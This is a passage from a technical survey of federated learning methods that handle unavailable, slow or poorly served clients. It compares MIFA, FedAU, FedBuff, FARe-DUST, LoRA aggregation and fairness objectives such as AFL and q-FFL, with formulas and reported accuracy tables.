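### MIFA: reusing each client's last update

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability*, propose a method that doesn't need participation rates. MIFA, short for Memory-augmented Impatient Federated Averaging, keeps the most recent update from every client and uses it whenever that client is absent. A round works as follows:

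1. The server sends the current model to all clients that are available.
2. Each of them trains locally and returns its update.
3. The server replaces the stored updates of these clients with the new ones and keeps the old ones for everyone else.
4. The server averages all $N$ stored updates, old and new, and moves the model by the result.

Every client thus has a weight of $1/N$ in every round, whether or not it is present. The method is "impatient" because the server never waits for a particular client. The drawback is that some stored updates were computed from an old version of the model.

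For losses with a single, well-defined minimum (strongly convex losses), the main part of the error after $T$ rounds is of the order

$$\frac{(1+\bar a)\,\sigma^2}{\mu N \tau T}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average number of rounds since the server last heard from a client, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the gradients, $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss and $\tau$ the number of local steps. Gu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this part by more than a constant factor. The rest of the error depends on the longest absence but shrinks faster, provided that absences don't grow as fast as training itself.

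If each client $i$ arrives at random with a fixed rate $q_i$, the number of rounds MIFA needs grows with the average of $1/q_i$. If the server instead picks clients at random and waits for all of them, the number of rounds depends on the largest $1/q_i$. Suppose 99 clients have a rate of 0.9 and one has a rate of 0.01. The average of $1/q_i$ is about 2.1 and the largest is 100, so one nearly absent client slows MIFA only a little but can greatly delay the other method.

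The proof needs stronger assumptions for neural networks, whose losses have a more complicated shape, including a fixed limit on how long each client can be absent.

MIFA also assumes that every client responds in the first round. If some don't, the server has no stored updates for them and leaves them out of the average. Gu and colleagues suggest waiting for everyone at the start. Ten hospitals could manage this, but in the simulation with real phone records, it took more than 48 hours for every phone to take part at least once. A phone that never responded would hold up training forever.

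Memory is another obstacle. With a million phones and a model of ten million four-byte parameters, the stored updates would fill 40 terabytes. Each phone could instead store its own last update and send only the difference between that and the new one, so the server would need to keep only the average. But each phone would then have to keep its update between rounds, and the average would still include outdated updates.

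### Unfinished work, late arrivals and early departures

A client may also finish only part of its training in a round, join late or leave for good. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Flexible Device Participation in Federated Learning*, compare three ways to handle unfinished work. Scheme A discards it. Scheme B accepts it with the usual weight. Scheme C multiplies the weight by the number of planned steps divided by the number completed, so a client that finishes three of five steps gets 5/3 of its usual weight. (This is close to the way FedNova corrects for unequal numbers of local steps.)

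If clients differ in how much work they complete, schemes A and B can converge to the wrong solution. Scheme C converges to the right one as long as rounds with completely absent clients become rare. It corrects for unfinished steps but gives zero weight to a client that returns nothing, so absent clients still lose influence in proportion to $q_i$. With thousands of phones, some client is absent in nearly every round, so scheme C's convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

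Ruan and colleagues recorded five patterns of how much work small Raspberry Pi computers completed while other programs competed for their processors. They added three patterns with low, medium and high bandwidth, in which a client could also return nothing. They then simulated 100 clients that each held a single digit from MNIST. When all clients followed the same pattern, the three schemes performed almost equally. With all eight patterns, scheme B, which keeps unfinished work, had 43.4% higher accuracy than scheme A, which discards it. Scheme C's accuracy was 6.9% higher than scheme B's.

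When a client joins late, the intended objective changes, and the model needs time to adapt. Tripling the newcomer's weight at first and then letting it fall back to normal can shorten that time. When the client joined MNIST training after 50 rounds, accuracy recovered in 55 rounds instead of 63. The benefit was smaller or absent when the client joined early, because the model hadn't yet settled.

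When a client leaves for good, the server can keep it in the objective or drop it. Keeping it leaves a permanent error, since no more updates arrive. Dropping it lets the model converge to the best solution for the remaining clients, and Ruan and colleagues recommend this if enough training time remains. This makes sense for a client that no longer wants the model. But a clinic that leaves because its connection is too poor may still need a model that works for its patients, and once the clinic is dropped from the objective, the training loss no longer includes the model's errors on its data.

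### Estimating participation rates during training

Participation rates are rarely known in advance, so Wang and Ji propose FedAU, in which each client estimates its own correction. The client multiplies its update by the average number of rounds from one participation to the next. If it takes part every fourth round on average, the multiplier is about 4, which is $1/q_i$ for a participation rate of 0.25. Each client needs to store only three numbers.

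Early estimates are unreliable, because one long absence can produce a huge multiplier. FedAU therefore cuts intervals off at $K$ rounds. A client that has been away for 50 rounds with $K = 50$ records an interval of 50 and starts counting again. This limits the noise but brings back some bias. In the long run a client gets a fraction

$$1-(1-q_i)^K$$

of its intended influence. With $K = 50$, this is practically 100% for a rate of 0.3, but 64% for a rate of 0.02 and 22% for a rate of 0.005. The rarest participants still lose influence, though far less than without any correction, when the fractions would be 2% and 0.5%.

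Wang and Ji tested FedAU on four image tasks with 250 clients, whose participation rates depended on the classes they held. The table gives test accuracy when clients participated at random and when they participated in regular cycles. "Known rates" refers to inverse-probability weighting with the true participation rates.

| Arrivals | Method | SVHN (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CINIC-10 (%) |
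|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average of arrivals | 87.2 | 74.1 | 48.8 | 56.6 |
| Random | Known rates | 88.4 | 77.0 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| Random | MIFA | 88.7 | 77.5 | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Random | FedAU, $K = 50$ | 89.6 | 77.3 | 52.1 | 62.7 |
| Cyclic | Plain average of arrivals | 85.5 | 73.3 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| Cyclic | Known rates | 88.7 | 76.1 | 50.8 | 59.8 |
| Cyclic | MIFA | 77.4 | 70.6 | 41.1 | 50.2 |
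| Cyclic | FedAU, $K = 50$ | 88.8 | 76.6 | 51.0 | 60.9 |

FedAU outperformed the plain average by 2 to 6 points. MIFA did well when clients arrived at random but worse than the plain average when they arrived in cycles, probably because its memory held very old updates from clients that had been away for long periods.

FedAU also did slightly better than weighting with the true rates. Wang and Ji attribute this to the fact that a client's actual participation can differ from what its rate predicts. A client with a rate of 0.02 should take part in 200 of 10,000 rounds, but anything from 172 to 228 would be unremarkable, so the best multiplier lies between about 44 and 58 rather than exactly at 50. The cutoff probably also helped by limiting the largest multipliers.

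These accuracies are again for the model as a whole, so they don't show how much the rarest participants gained. The method also needs each client to return several times, but a phone in a very large system may take part only once. Wang and Ji suggest that phones of the same model in the same area could share one record. Sharing records would correct for differences between groups of phones but not within them.

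### When participation rates change over time

An average over the whole history can mislead if a client's availability changes, for example because its owner moves or goes on holiday. FedAWE, the method proposed in *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability*, uses only the number of rounds since the client last took part. A client that returns after missing four rounds multiplies its update by five. By the end of any round in which a client takes part, its multipliers add up to the number of rounds so far, so all the clients in that round have the same total, however irregularly they took part before.

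Multiplying one update by five isn't the same as training five times, so some bias remains. FedAWE reduces this bias by changing when the server sends out the model. A returning client continues from the last version it received, and the server sends the new average only afterwards, to the clients that contributed to it. Clients gradually mix their models through the server, which the paper calls implicit gossiping. The method provably converges even if the participation rates are unknown, but each client must have some minimum chance of taking part in every round.

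Phones that charge overnight don't meet this condition, since their chance of being available is close to zero during the day. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition in a successor called FedSWE. A client's chance may fall to zero at times, as long as its average over a fixed window of rounds stays above a minimum.

FedSWE also steadies the model, which fluctuated considerably under FedAWE, by including $k$ copies of the current model in each average. If $k$ is 100 and ten clients take part, the model moves only 10/110, or 9%, of the way towards their average. Xiang and colleagues found that setting $k$ to about the number of clients generally works well. With a much larger $k$, the model would hardly learn.

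The proof still assumes that clients come and go independently of each other, which isn't true of phones in the same time zone. However, the paper also reports notable improvements in experiments with correlated participation.

### Inviting unreliable clients more often

A server can also change which clients it invites and leave their updates as they are, as Wang and colleagues do in FedCote, their method for wireless networks. The server can't always give clients with weak connections more bandwidth or power, because they may use different networks with settings it doesn't control. But it can invite them more often to make up for failed transmissions.

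FedCote chooses selection probabilities so that the mix of classes in the arriving updates matches the mix in the whole dataset. This requires knowing each client's failure probability and class proportions. In the simulation with 20 clients, the last two classes should have 20% of the influence, but only two clients could send updates for them, and each failed 80% of the time. Under the $p_i q_i$ formula, those two clients would need half of all invitations, and about half of all transmissions would then fail, compared with a third under ordinary selection. The correction therefore uses more battery power and bandwidth, mostly for the clients with the worst connections.

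In the experiments with two classes per client, FedCote reached 91.5% accuracy on MNIST, about the same as without failures and 7.4 points above FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 it reached 75.2%, which was 6.6 points above FedAvg and 1.9 points below the result without failures.

However, FedCote balances classes rather than clients. It never selects the four clients whose transmissions always fail, and the model learns their classes only because other clients hold similar images. In another test on CIFAR-10, the researchers gave 80% or 90% of the data to half of the clients, including those four. FedCote was then somewhat less accurate than training without failures, which the researchers attribute partly to losing all of those four clients' images.

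## Letting slow devices send late, partial or compressed updates

A server can also accept late or partial updates from slow devices, give them a smaller model to train, or have them compress what they send. These methods include clients that a deadline or speed threshold would exclude, though these clients usually have less influence than fast ones.

### Late updates and the buffer

In asynchronous training, each device downloads the current model when it is ready, trains, and uploads its update when it finishes, instead of working in rounds with other devices. In the simplest version, FedAsync, the server changes the model after every update. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedBuff, in which the server collects $K$ updates in a buffer, averages them and releases a new version of the model. A buffer of ten updates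 worked well on all of the paper's three datasets.

The measure of efficiency was the number of device trips, each consisting of a download, a pass over the local data and an upload. With 1,000 devices training at once, FedBuff reached 90% accuracy on images of celebrities' faces after 31,900 trips, while FedAsync needed 37,100. The best synchronous method needed 104,000 because it used 1,000 updates for each new version of the model. The asynchronous methods also save time because the server doesn't wait for stragglers.

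The price is staleness, which *FedStaleWeight* (2024) defines as the difference between the current version number and the version from which the client started. If a phone downloads version 40 and the server uses its update at version 51, the staleness is 11. The update then points in a direction that was right for an older model. Nguyen and colleagues limit the damage by multiplying each update by

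$$s(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the staleness. An update with a staleness of 11 gets 29% of its normal weight.

A slow device can therefore lose influence both because it sends fewer updates and because the discount shrinks the ones it sends. If devices start again as soon as they finish, one with a one-minute cycle contributes ten times as often as one with a ten-minute cycle. Suppose ten phones have a one-minute cycle and ten have a ten-minute cycle, all with the same amount of data. Together they send 11 updates a minute, so a server with a buffer of ten releases 1.1 versions a minute. Staleness is about 1 for the fast phones and 11 for the slow ones. The table shows the slow group's share of the total weight, which should be 50%.

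| How phones start | Without discount | With discount |
|---|---|---|
| Each phone restarts at once | 9% | 4% |
| The server starts equal numbers from both groups | 50% | 29% |

The second row assumes that new versions appear at the same pace, but the server picks a new phone from a large population whenever one finishes. A slow phone then takes longer to respond but still contributes once per invitation, which probably explains why Huba and colleagues saw no bias against slow phones when Meta trained asynchronously. Twenty hospitals that all train continuously are closer to the first row.

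### Keeping every client in the average

Chang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning*, study late updates. They split the error in each server step into sampling noise, bias from using only some of the clients, and delay. Collecting updates in a buffer reduces the noise but not the bias, because most of the updates still come from fast clients. Delay makes the bias worse because, while a slow client trains, the others keep pulling the model towards their own data.

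Chang and colleagues' method, ACE, resembles MIFA but has no rounds. Whenever a new gradient arrives, the server updates the model with the average of every client's latest gradient. Chang and colleagues prove a convergence bound that doesn't depend on how much the clients' data differ, provided that delays are bounded and each client sends a single gradient rather than the result of several local steps. In simulations with 100 clients on CIFAR-10, where they measured only overall accuracy, ACE did especially well when clients' data differed strongly.

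A client that leaves for good would stay in this average forever, so a second version, ACED, ignores gradients computed from a model more than a set number of versions old. When up to 70% of clients dropped out halfway through training, ACED held up better than the other methods. Limits of 10 to 50 versions worked well when delays averaged five versions. But the limit can exclude slow clients again. In the example with twenty phones, ACED would release a new version each time an update arrived, or 11 a minute. A phone with a ten-minute cycle would return a gradient computed from a model about 110 versions old, so a limit of 50 would always exclude it.

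Some evidence suggests that late updates can be worse than none. In *Resilient Federated Learning on Embedded Devices with Constrained Network Connectivity*, Li, Liu and colleagues trained ten clients asynchronously and made some of them either drop out or respond at a third of the normal rate. Staleness consistently reduced accuracy more than dropouts did. However, all clients in these runs had the same kind of data, so the model could learn everything it needed from the fast ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about slow clients with unusual data, which are the main reason to accept late updates.

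### What a model learns from stragglers

In *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024), Hard, Girgis and colleagues tested that case. They simulated each client's total time as the sum of communication time, a fixed overhead, and training time proportional to its number of examples, with random variation in each part. In one scenario, all clients' speeds came from the same distributions, so stragglers differed from other clients mainly in how much data they had. In the other, clients with particular kinds of data also had slower connections and processors.

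In the handwriting dataset EMNIST, only 800 of the 3,400 clients had the digits 0 to 4. In the second scenario, those 800 clients took a median of 152 seconds, and the others took 59. The researchers also gave only slow clients the vehicle images in CIFAR-100 and the posts about mathematics or C++ from the programming forum Stack Overflow. "Straggler accuracy" is the model's accuracy on new examples of these classes, so it can improve only if the model learns from the slow clients.

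The table below compares the methods on next-word prediction with Stack Overflow data in the first, easier scenario. FedAdam is a version of FedAvg in which the server adapts the size of its steps.

| Method | Straggler accuracy (%) | Total accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAdam, waiting for everyone | 25.6 | 25.4 | 1,003 |
| FeAST-on-MSG | 25.2 | 26.1 | 81 |
| FARe-DUST | 25.0 | 25.4 | 93 |
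| FedAdam with over-selection | 24.9 | 25.2 | 93 |
| FedAvg, waiting for everyone | 23.7 | 23.6 | 996 |
| FedBuff | 23.3 | 23.4 | 97 |
| FedAvg with a time limit on training | 21.7 | 22.7 | 80 |
| FedAvg with over-selection | 20.9 | 22.4 | 113 |

Hard and colleagues write that over-selection did not harm synchronous methods here, but FedAvg lost 2.8 points of straggler accuracy. Most other differences are small, probably because people who post about C++ write much like everyone else on the site.

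In the second scenario, over-selection generally reduced both straggler and total accuracy. FedBuff trained quickly on EMNIST, but its straggler accuracy was poor and fluctuated widely. A time limit on local training helped slow clients to report, but they completed only part of a pass over their data while fast clients completed more than one. Because slow clients took fewer steps, they had less influence on the shared model, and straggler accuracy fell.

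These results are less favourable to FedBuff than Meta's. Huba and colleagues looked at phones with a lot of data, an easier test than classes that exist only on slow phones. Hard and colleagues also had trouble getting FedBuff to train steadily on Stack Overflow and think a larger buffer with more clients in parallel might have helped. They describe FedBuff as avoiding staleness discounts, although Nguyen and colleagues recommend one.

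### Teaching fast clients what slow ones learned

Hard and colleagues developed FARe-DUST and FeAST-on-MSG. In both methods, the server selects more clients than it needs and ends each round once the fastest have sent their updates, but it keeps the round's record open to add updates that arrive late.

FARe-DUST passes on what stragglers learned through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs:

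1. The server keeps the combined updates of the last $k$ rounds and adds each late update to the round it came from.
2. For each newly selected client, it picks one of these past rounds at random and applies that round's update to the current model. The result is a "teacher".
3. The client downloads the current model and the teacher, then trains on the loss $F_i(x) + \rho\,\psi_i(x)$, where $\psi_i$ measures how far its outputs differ from the teacher's on its own data and $\rho$ sets how much this matters.

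In this way, a client can learn something about digits missing from its own data. If the teacher model gives a badly written 7 a 20% chance of being a 1, the client's model learns from that probability something about what a 1 looks like.

Distillation avoids applying old updates directly to the shared model, but stragglers then influence it only indirectly. The setting $\rho$ limits this influence, and updates more than $k$ rounds late have none. Every client, including those with slow connections, must also download a second model.

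FeAST-on-MSG maintains a second model on the server, which becomes the final product. Fast clients train the main model as usual. After a longer wait, the server uses the complete set of updates from each round to adjust the second model, which it also keeps close to the main one by averaging. New rounds continue during the wait, so even waiting for 99% of clients adds little to total training time.

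In the second scenario, FeAST-on-MSG reached 99.3% straggler accuracy on EMNIST and 58.6% on CIFAR-100, but its total accuracy was the lowest of all the methods on both. The researchers had tuned every method for straggler accuracy alone, which led FeAST-on-MSG to take large steps on the second model. The imbalance had reversed, now favouring the slow clients' classes over everyone else's. FARe-DUST gave the most consistent results across tasks. On CIFAR-100 it had the highest straggler accuracy and trained more than 2.5 times as fast as FedAdam, which had the second-highest.

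The simulation selected all clients with equal probability. Real stragglers may also be available less often, and neither method helps a phone that the server never selects.

### Uploads with missing pieces

A slow client can also be on time if the server accepts an incomplete upload. *Loss Tolerant Federated Learning* (Zhou, Fang and Hui, 2021) measured the effects of speed thresholds and proposed accepting incomplete uploads instead. In its scheme, called ThrowRightAway, each client reports whether its connection meets the usual standard, but the server selects clients at random whatever they report. If data packets go missing, clients with good connections send them again. For the others, the server sets the missing parameters to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

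The printed formula contains an error. It takes the average of the $n$ intact models and adds the rescaled average of the $m$ damaged ones, so the result is twice as large as it should be. The correct version divides by the total number of clients:

$$W = \frac{1}{n+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i \;+\; \frac{1}{1-r}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat W_j\right)$$

Here $W_i$ is an intact model, $\hat W_j$ is a damaged one with zeros where data was lost, and $r$ is the fraction of packets lost. This applies inverse-probability weighting to each parameter instead of each client. Slow clients keep their intended weight on average if packets go missing at random, but their contributions become noisier.

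Correcting for lost packets by rescaling whole models instead of updates adds needless noise, as it does with inverse-probability weighting of clients. Suppose training changes a parameter from 0.50 to 0.51, and half the packets are lost. The server then ends up with either 0 or, after rescaling, 1.02. If clients sent only the change, it would end up with 0 or 0.02.

Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme with q-FedAvg on their synthetic data, where 30% of clients had poor connections. In the table, clients' data differ more under (2, 2) than under (1, 1).

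| Treatment of slow clients | (1, 1): average (%) | (1, 1): worst tenth (%) | (2, 2): average (%) | (2, 2): worst tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 55.0 | 0 | 62.3 | 0 |
| Included, 10% of packets lost | 61.6 | 6.0 | 69.7 | 9.8 |
| Included, 30% lost | 59.4 | 4.1 | 55.4 | 0 |
| Included, 50% lost | 51.0 | 0 | 55.0 | 2.8 |

With (1, 1) data and no exclusion or loss, average accuracy was 64.2%, so accepting uploads with 10% missing recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost through exclusion. Average accuracy fell below the level with exclusion at 50% loss on both datasets, and already at 30% on the more varied data. When only 10% of clients had poor connections, excluding them gave slightly higher overall accuracy than including them with 10% loss.

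Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ThrowRightAway doesn't improve plain FedAvg when packets are lost. The gains depend on q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients with high error. Combined with the personalisation method pFedMe, ThrowRightAway raised the shared model's accuracy by up to 20% but lowered the personal models' accuracy by about 1%.

In the paper's network data, 90% of users lost fewer than 10% of packets, which is the range where the method works. But the scheme also lets a slow client stop uploading when its time is up, and treats the unsent part as lost. If the server allows enough time for uploads at 2 Mbit/s, a phone at 1.8 Mbit/s loses 10% of its model and a phone at 1 Mbit/s loses half. The method therefore mainly helps phones just below the required speed. If phones send parameters in a fixed order, the same part is always missing, and rescaling can't correct for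 that.

### Smaller models for weaker devices

In sub-model training, a weak device downloads, trains and uploads only a chosen subset of the network's parameters, which saves computation as well as bandwidth. The server averages each parameter over the clients that trained it.

In FjORD and HeteroFL, two influential methods from 2021, the smaller models are nested inside the larger ones. A phone that can handle half the width of the network always gets the same first half of the neurons in each layer. It therefore trains only the connections between the first half of one layer and the first half of the next, which are a quarter of the total. Its effective weight is zero for the other three quarters, which only stronger devices train, however often the phone takes part and however the server weights its updates. If the phone later uses the full model, most of the parameters will never have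 been trained on its data or on data from any similarly weak phone.

An earlier method, Federated Dropout, chooses at random which neurons a device trains in each round, so every part of the model eventually learns from every device. Wang, Nair and Mahajan (2023) observed in *FLuID* that 15% to 30% of neurons hardly changed after the first 30% of training, so their method leaves such neurons out of the slow clients' models. The server first times all clients and compares the slowest with the next slowest. If they need 125 and 100 seconds, the slowest gets a model of about 80% of full size. The server identifies the neurons to leave out from the fast clients' updates, since only those clients train the whole model, and repeats the process regularly.

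On five Android phones, one of them a straggler, FLuID cut the straggler's training time from 10–32% above the target to within 10% of it. When the straggler trained a half-size model, FLuID reached 80.1% accuracy on handwriting, compared with 79.7% for FjORD's fixed order and 79.2% for random choice. On the other two datasets, the three methods were within half a point of each other. In larger simulations, where a fifth of the clients were stragglers, FLuID did much better than excluding the stragglers.

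All of these are averages over clients, so they don't show how accurate the model was for the stragglers. FLuID also uses fast clients' data to determine which neurons slow clients can update. A neuron that has stopped changing on the fast clients might still need to change for a slow client with different data, but the server would leave it out. The selection changes during training, so the exclusion isn't necessarily permanent, but a neuron that no longer changes on fast devices is likely to stay excluded.

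### Compressing some clients' updates more than others

Compression rarely saved time on the phones that Yang and colleagues simulated, because training took longer than uploading. Hard and colleagues report a similar pattern for a production model that recognises spoken keywords. Uploading 1.3 megabytes took a median of 5 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for training. Compression can matter more with larger models or worse connections.

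A common way to compress an update is sparsification, where the client sends only the $k$ largest changes and their positions. To avoid losing many small changes, a client can use error feedback, which means saving what it didn't send and adding it to its next update. If a parameter should change by 0.001 in each round and the client sends only changes of at least 0.01, it sends the accumulated change after ten rounds. This works for a hospital that takes part regularly, but a phone that takes part only once never sends the changes it saved.

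If the compression ratio differs between clients, so does their influence, because the server treats everything a client leaves out as no change. Two methods from 2025 set each client's ratio by almost opposite criteria. *FedBand*, by Alanazi, Fahim and colleagues, favours the clients on which the model performs worst. The server divides a fixed upload budget among clients each round in proportion to an importance score, which is either the client's loss on its own validation data or the size of its gradient. It also weights the updates by validation loss. The first table column gives the total upload budget per round; full updates would take about 5,500 megabytes. Each result gives the accuracy for the worst-performing client, then the average over clients.

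| Data and budget | Full updates (%) | Same ratio for all (%) | FedBand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, slight differences, 10 MB | 72 / 80 | 56 / 74 | 74 / 82 |
| CIFAR-10, larger differences, 10 MB | 60 / 77 | 51 / 70 | 64 / 79 |
| Network traffic, moderate differences, 5 MB | 72 / 95 | 82 / 95 | 89 / 95 |
| Network traffic, large differences, 5 MB | 38 / 88 | 38 / 87 | 49 / 90 |

Compressing updates by a factor of several hundred doesn't normally make a model better than sending them in full, so part of the gain probably comes from the loss-based aggregation weights. The methods in the other two columns weighted clients by dataset size, and the experiments don't separate the effect of compression from that of weighting. With large differences in the traffic data, FedProx with full updates did better than FedBand, reaching 60% for the worst-served client and 94% on average.

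FedBand also creates imbalance, because some clients got no bandwidth in some rounds when the bandwidth budget was tightest and the data differed strongly between clients. Alanazi and colleagues don't describe error feedback that would save those clients' updates for later. The method also assumes clients share one pool of bandwidth, as they might at a single mobile mast, and it can't give a phone more capacity than its own connection has.

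Li and colleagues propose AdaFL in their study of unreliable networks. It gives higher scores to clients with good connections whose gradients point in the same direction as the shared model's last step. All clients participate equally during a warm-up period, but afterwards only those with the highest scores send updates. Among these, clients with lower scores compress their updates more. Compression shrank updates from 1.64 megabytes to between 8 and 420 kilobytes, a factor of 4 to 210, and clients accumulated what they didn't send.

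With ten clients and non-identical data, synchronous AdaFL reached 87.5% on MNIST with 233 updates, while FedAvg reached 86.9% with 400. The asynchronous version reached 89.1% with 172 updates, compared with 88.0% for FedBuff with 400. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy for individual clients, although AdaFL could easily harm some of them. A rural clinic with rare cases and a slow connection would score badly on both of AdaFL's criteria, so it would send fewer updates and compress them more. FedBand would probably give the same clinic a large share of the budget.

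### Adapters for large language models

Most federated methods for large language models avoid sending full updates, usually by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If a layer has a weight matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, LoRA adds the product $BA$, where $B$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns. Clients send only $A$ and $B$, so the upload falls from $nm$ numbers to $r(n+m)$. With $n = m = 4096$ and rank $r = 8$, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction. At two bytes per number and 2 Mbit/s, uploading the changes to this matrix takes half a second instead of more than two minutes.

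Weaker devices can use a lower rank, but then the matrices have different shapes and the server can't simply average them. *PreLort* (2026) notes that servers often fill the gaps with zeros. If eight clients use rank 4 and two use rank 16, a plain average of rows 5 to 16 of $A$ includes eight sets of zeros, which shrink the result to a fifth of the average for the two rank-16 clients alone.

Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately causes another problem, even when all ranks are equal. For two clients, the product of the averages is

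$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

The last two terms combine one client's $B$ with the other's $A$, and neither client trained them to work together. *PreLort* avoids these terms by having clients send gradients, which the server combines segment by segment. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) describes FLoRA, which stacks the clients' matrices instead of averaging them. It also proposes SPRA-LoRA, which fixes $A$ at random values that change from time to time. Clients then train only $B$, which halves their overhead. Each client also sets its learning rate according to its rank.

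A server can also multiply out each client's $BA$, average the full-size results and split the average into new small matrices, as FlexLoRA does. This solves the problem of different shapes but not the imbalance. *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity* (2026) calculates what share of clients can contribute to each direction $i$ of the update:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{number of clients with rank at least } i}{\text{number of clients}}$$

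In the example with ten clients, this share is 1 for the first four directions and 0.2 for the other twelve. Averaging over all clients weakens those twelve, and the update can collapse towards the lowest rank in the federation. The strong clients then gain little from their extra capacity. If the server instead averages each direction only over the clients that train it, the twelve directions keep their full size, but weak devices contribute nothing to them, as with the outer parameters in FjORD.

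## Averaging rules that favour poorly served clients

A client can report on time in every round and still get a poor model, because ordinary averaging produces a model that mainly suits the majority. To counteract this, a server can check how well the current model works for each client and use the results when it combines updates. Some methods give more weight to clients with a high loss. Others adjust the shared step so that it harms none of the clients in the round.

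### Training for the worst mixture of clients

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, questioned the assumption that a model's future users will resemble its training data. Expensive phones, which technical users favour, might supply most of the data for a model that mostly serves other people. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) therefore prepares for any mixture of clients:

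$$\min_x \; \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \sum_i \lambda_i F_i(x)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is client $i$'s possible share among future users, and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures the designer considers possible. If every mixture is possible, the maximum puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss of the worst-served client. The algorithm adjusts the model to lower the weighted loss and adjusts the weights to raise it, which moves weight towards clients the model serves badly.

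In the earlier example of predicting patients' length of stay, suppose there are ten hospitals of equal size, with an average stay of 4 days at nine of them and 14 days at the tenth. Ordinary averaging still predicts 5 days, while AFL predicts 9, which is 5 days away from every hospital's average.

Mohri and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can leave the worst-served client worse off than AFL does, however much data there is. In their example, two equally large clients predict one of two classes. At the first client the answer is always class 1, and at the second it is random, with each class equally likely. Ordinary averaging gives class 1 a probability of 3/4, so the second client's loss is 0.84. AFL lowers that probability to 1/2, which reduces the second client's loss to 0.69. But the first client's loss rises from 0.29 to 0.69, a larger change than the second client's improvement.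 No model could bring the second client's loss below 0.69, because its answers are random.

AFL is also hard to apply to individual phones. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that AFL's statistical guarantee depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. The paper therefore pools clients into groups and protects the worst-served group, as Mohri and colleagues had suggested for large federations. A badly served phone in a well-served group then gets no special protection. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026), a later paper on unknown mixtures, also allows clients' true shares to differ from their shares of the data.

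### q-FFL: choosing how much a high loss counts

Li and colleagues wanted a less rigid rule that would work with more than the two or three clients in the first AFL experiments. Their objective, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, raises each client's loss to a power:

$$\min_x \; \sum_i \frac{p_i}{q+1}\, F_i(x)^{q+1}$$

Its gradient is $\sum_i p_i F_i(x)^q\, \nabla F_i(x)$, so each client's gradient is weighted by $p_i F_i(x)^q$. If two clients have equal amounts of data and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the client with the higher loss gets 5 times the weight of the other at $q = 1$ and 3,125 times at $q = 5$. At $q = 0$ the objective is the ordinary one, and as $q$ grows it approaches AFL. The table shows the effect on the ten hospitals.

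| Objective | Model settles at | Error at the nine (days) | Error at the tenth (days) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($q = 0$) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| $q = 1$ | 7.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| $q = 5$ | 8.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| AFL | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

A federated version of q-FFL, called q-FedAvg, lets clients take many local steps:

1. The server selects clients with probability $p_i$ and sends them the current model.
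2. Each client calculates the model's loss $F_i$ on its own data, trains as usual and obtains its update $\Delta_i$.
3. The client multiplies the update by $F_i^q$ and sends the result, along with a number that the server needs to set the length of the step.
4. The server combines what it receives:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\sum_{i \in S_t} F_i^q\, \Delta_i}{\sum_{i \in S_t} \left( F_i^q + q\,L\,F_i^{q-1}\,\|\Delta_i\|^2 \right)}$$

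The constant $L$ bounds the curvature of the ordinary loss. Raising losses to a power changes the curvature, so each value of $q$ would normally need its own learning rate. The second term in the denominator shortens the step to compensate, so the operator has to estimate $L$ only once, at $q = 0$. Clients with larger datasets still have more influence, because they are more likely to be selected and take more local steps.

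In the original experiments, q-FFL reduced the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on average without changing average accuracy. This result made q-FFL the standard comparison for later methods.

### Other formulas, and waiting before intervening

Hahn, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making*, showed that several fairness methods are versions of one rule, which multiplies a client's dataset-size weight by a factor that grows with its loss. The last column gives the ratio of weights for two clients with equally large datasets and losses of 0.2 and 1.0.

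| Method | Weight proportional to | Example setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | $n_i$ | – | 1 : 1 |
| q-FedAvg | $n_i F_i^q$ | $q = 1$ | 1 : 5 |
| TERM | $n_i \exp(\lambda F_i)$ | $\lambda = 1$ | 1 : 2.2 |
| PropFair | $n_i / (M - F_i)$ | $M = 2$ | 1 : 1.8 |

Hahn and colleagues criticise these rules for calculating the weights from scratch in each round, when the server receives only one loss per client. Losses also have no upper limit, so one extreme value can dominate. Their method, AAggFF, also uses the losses from earlier rounds. It divides each loss by the round's average and maps the result to a fixed range, so a loss a hundred times the average counts little more than one ten times the average.

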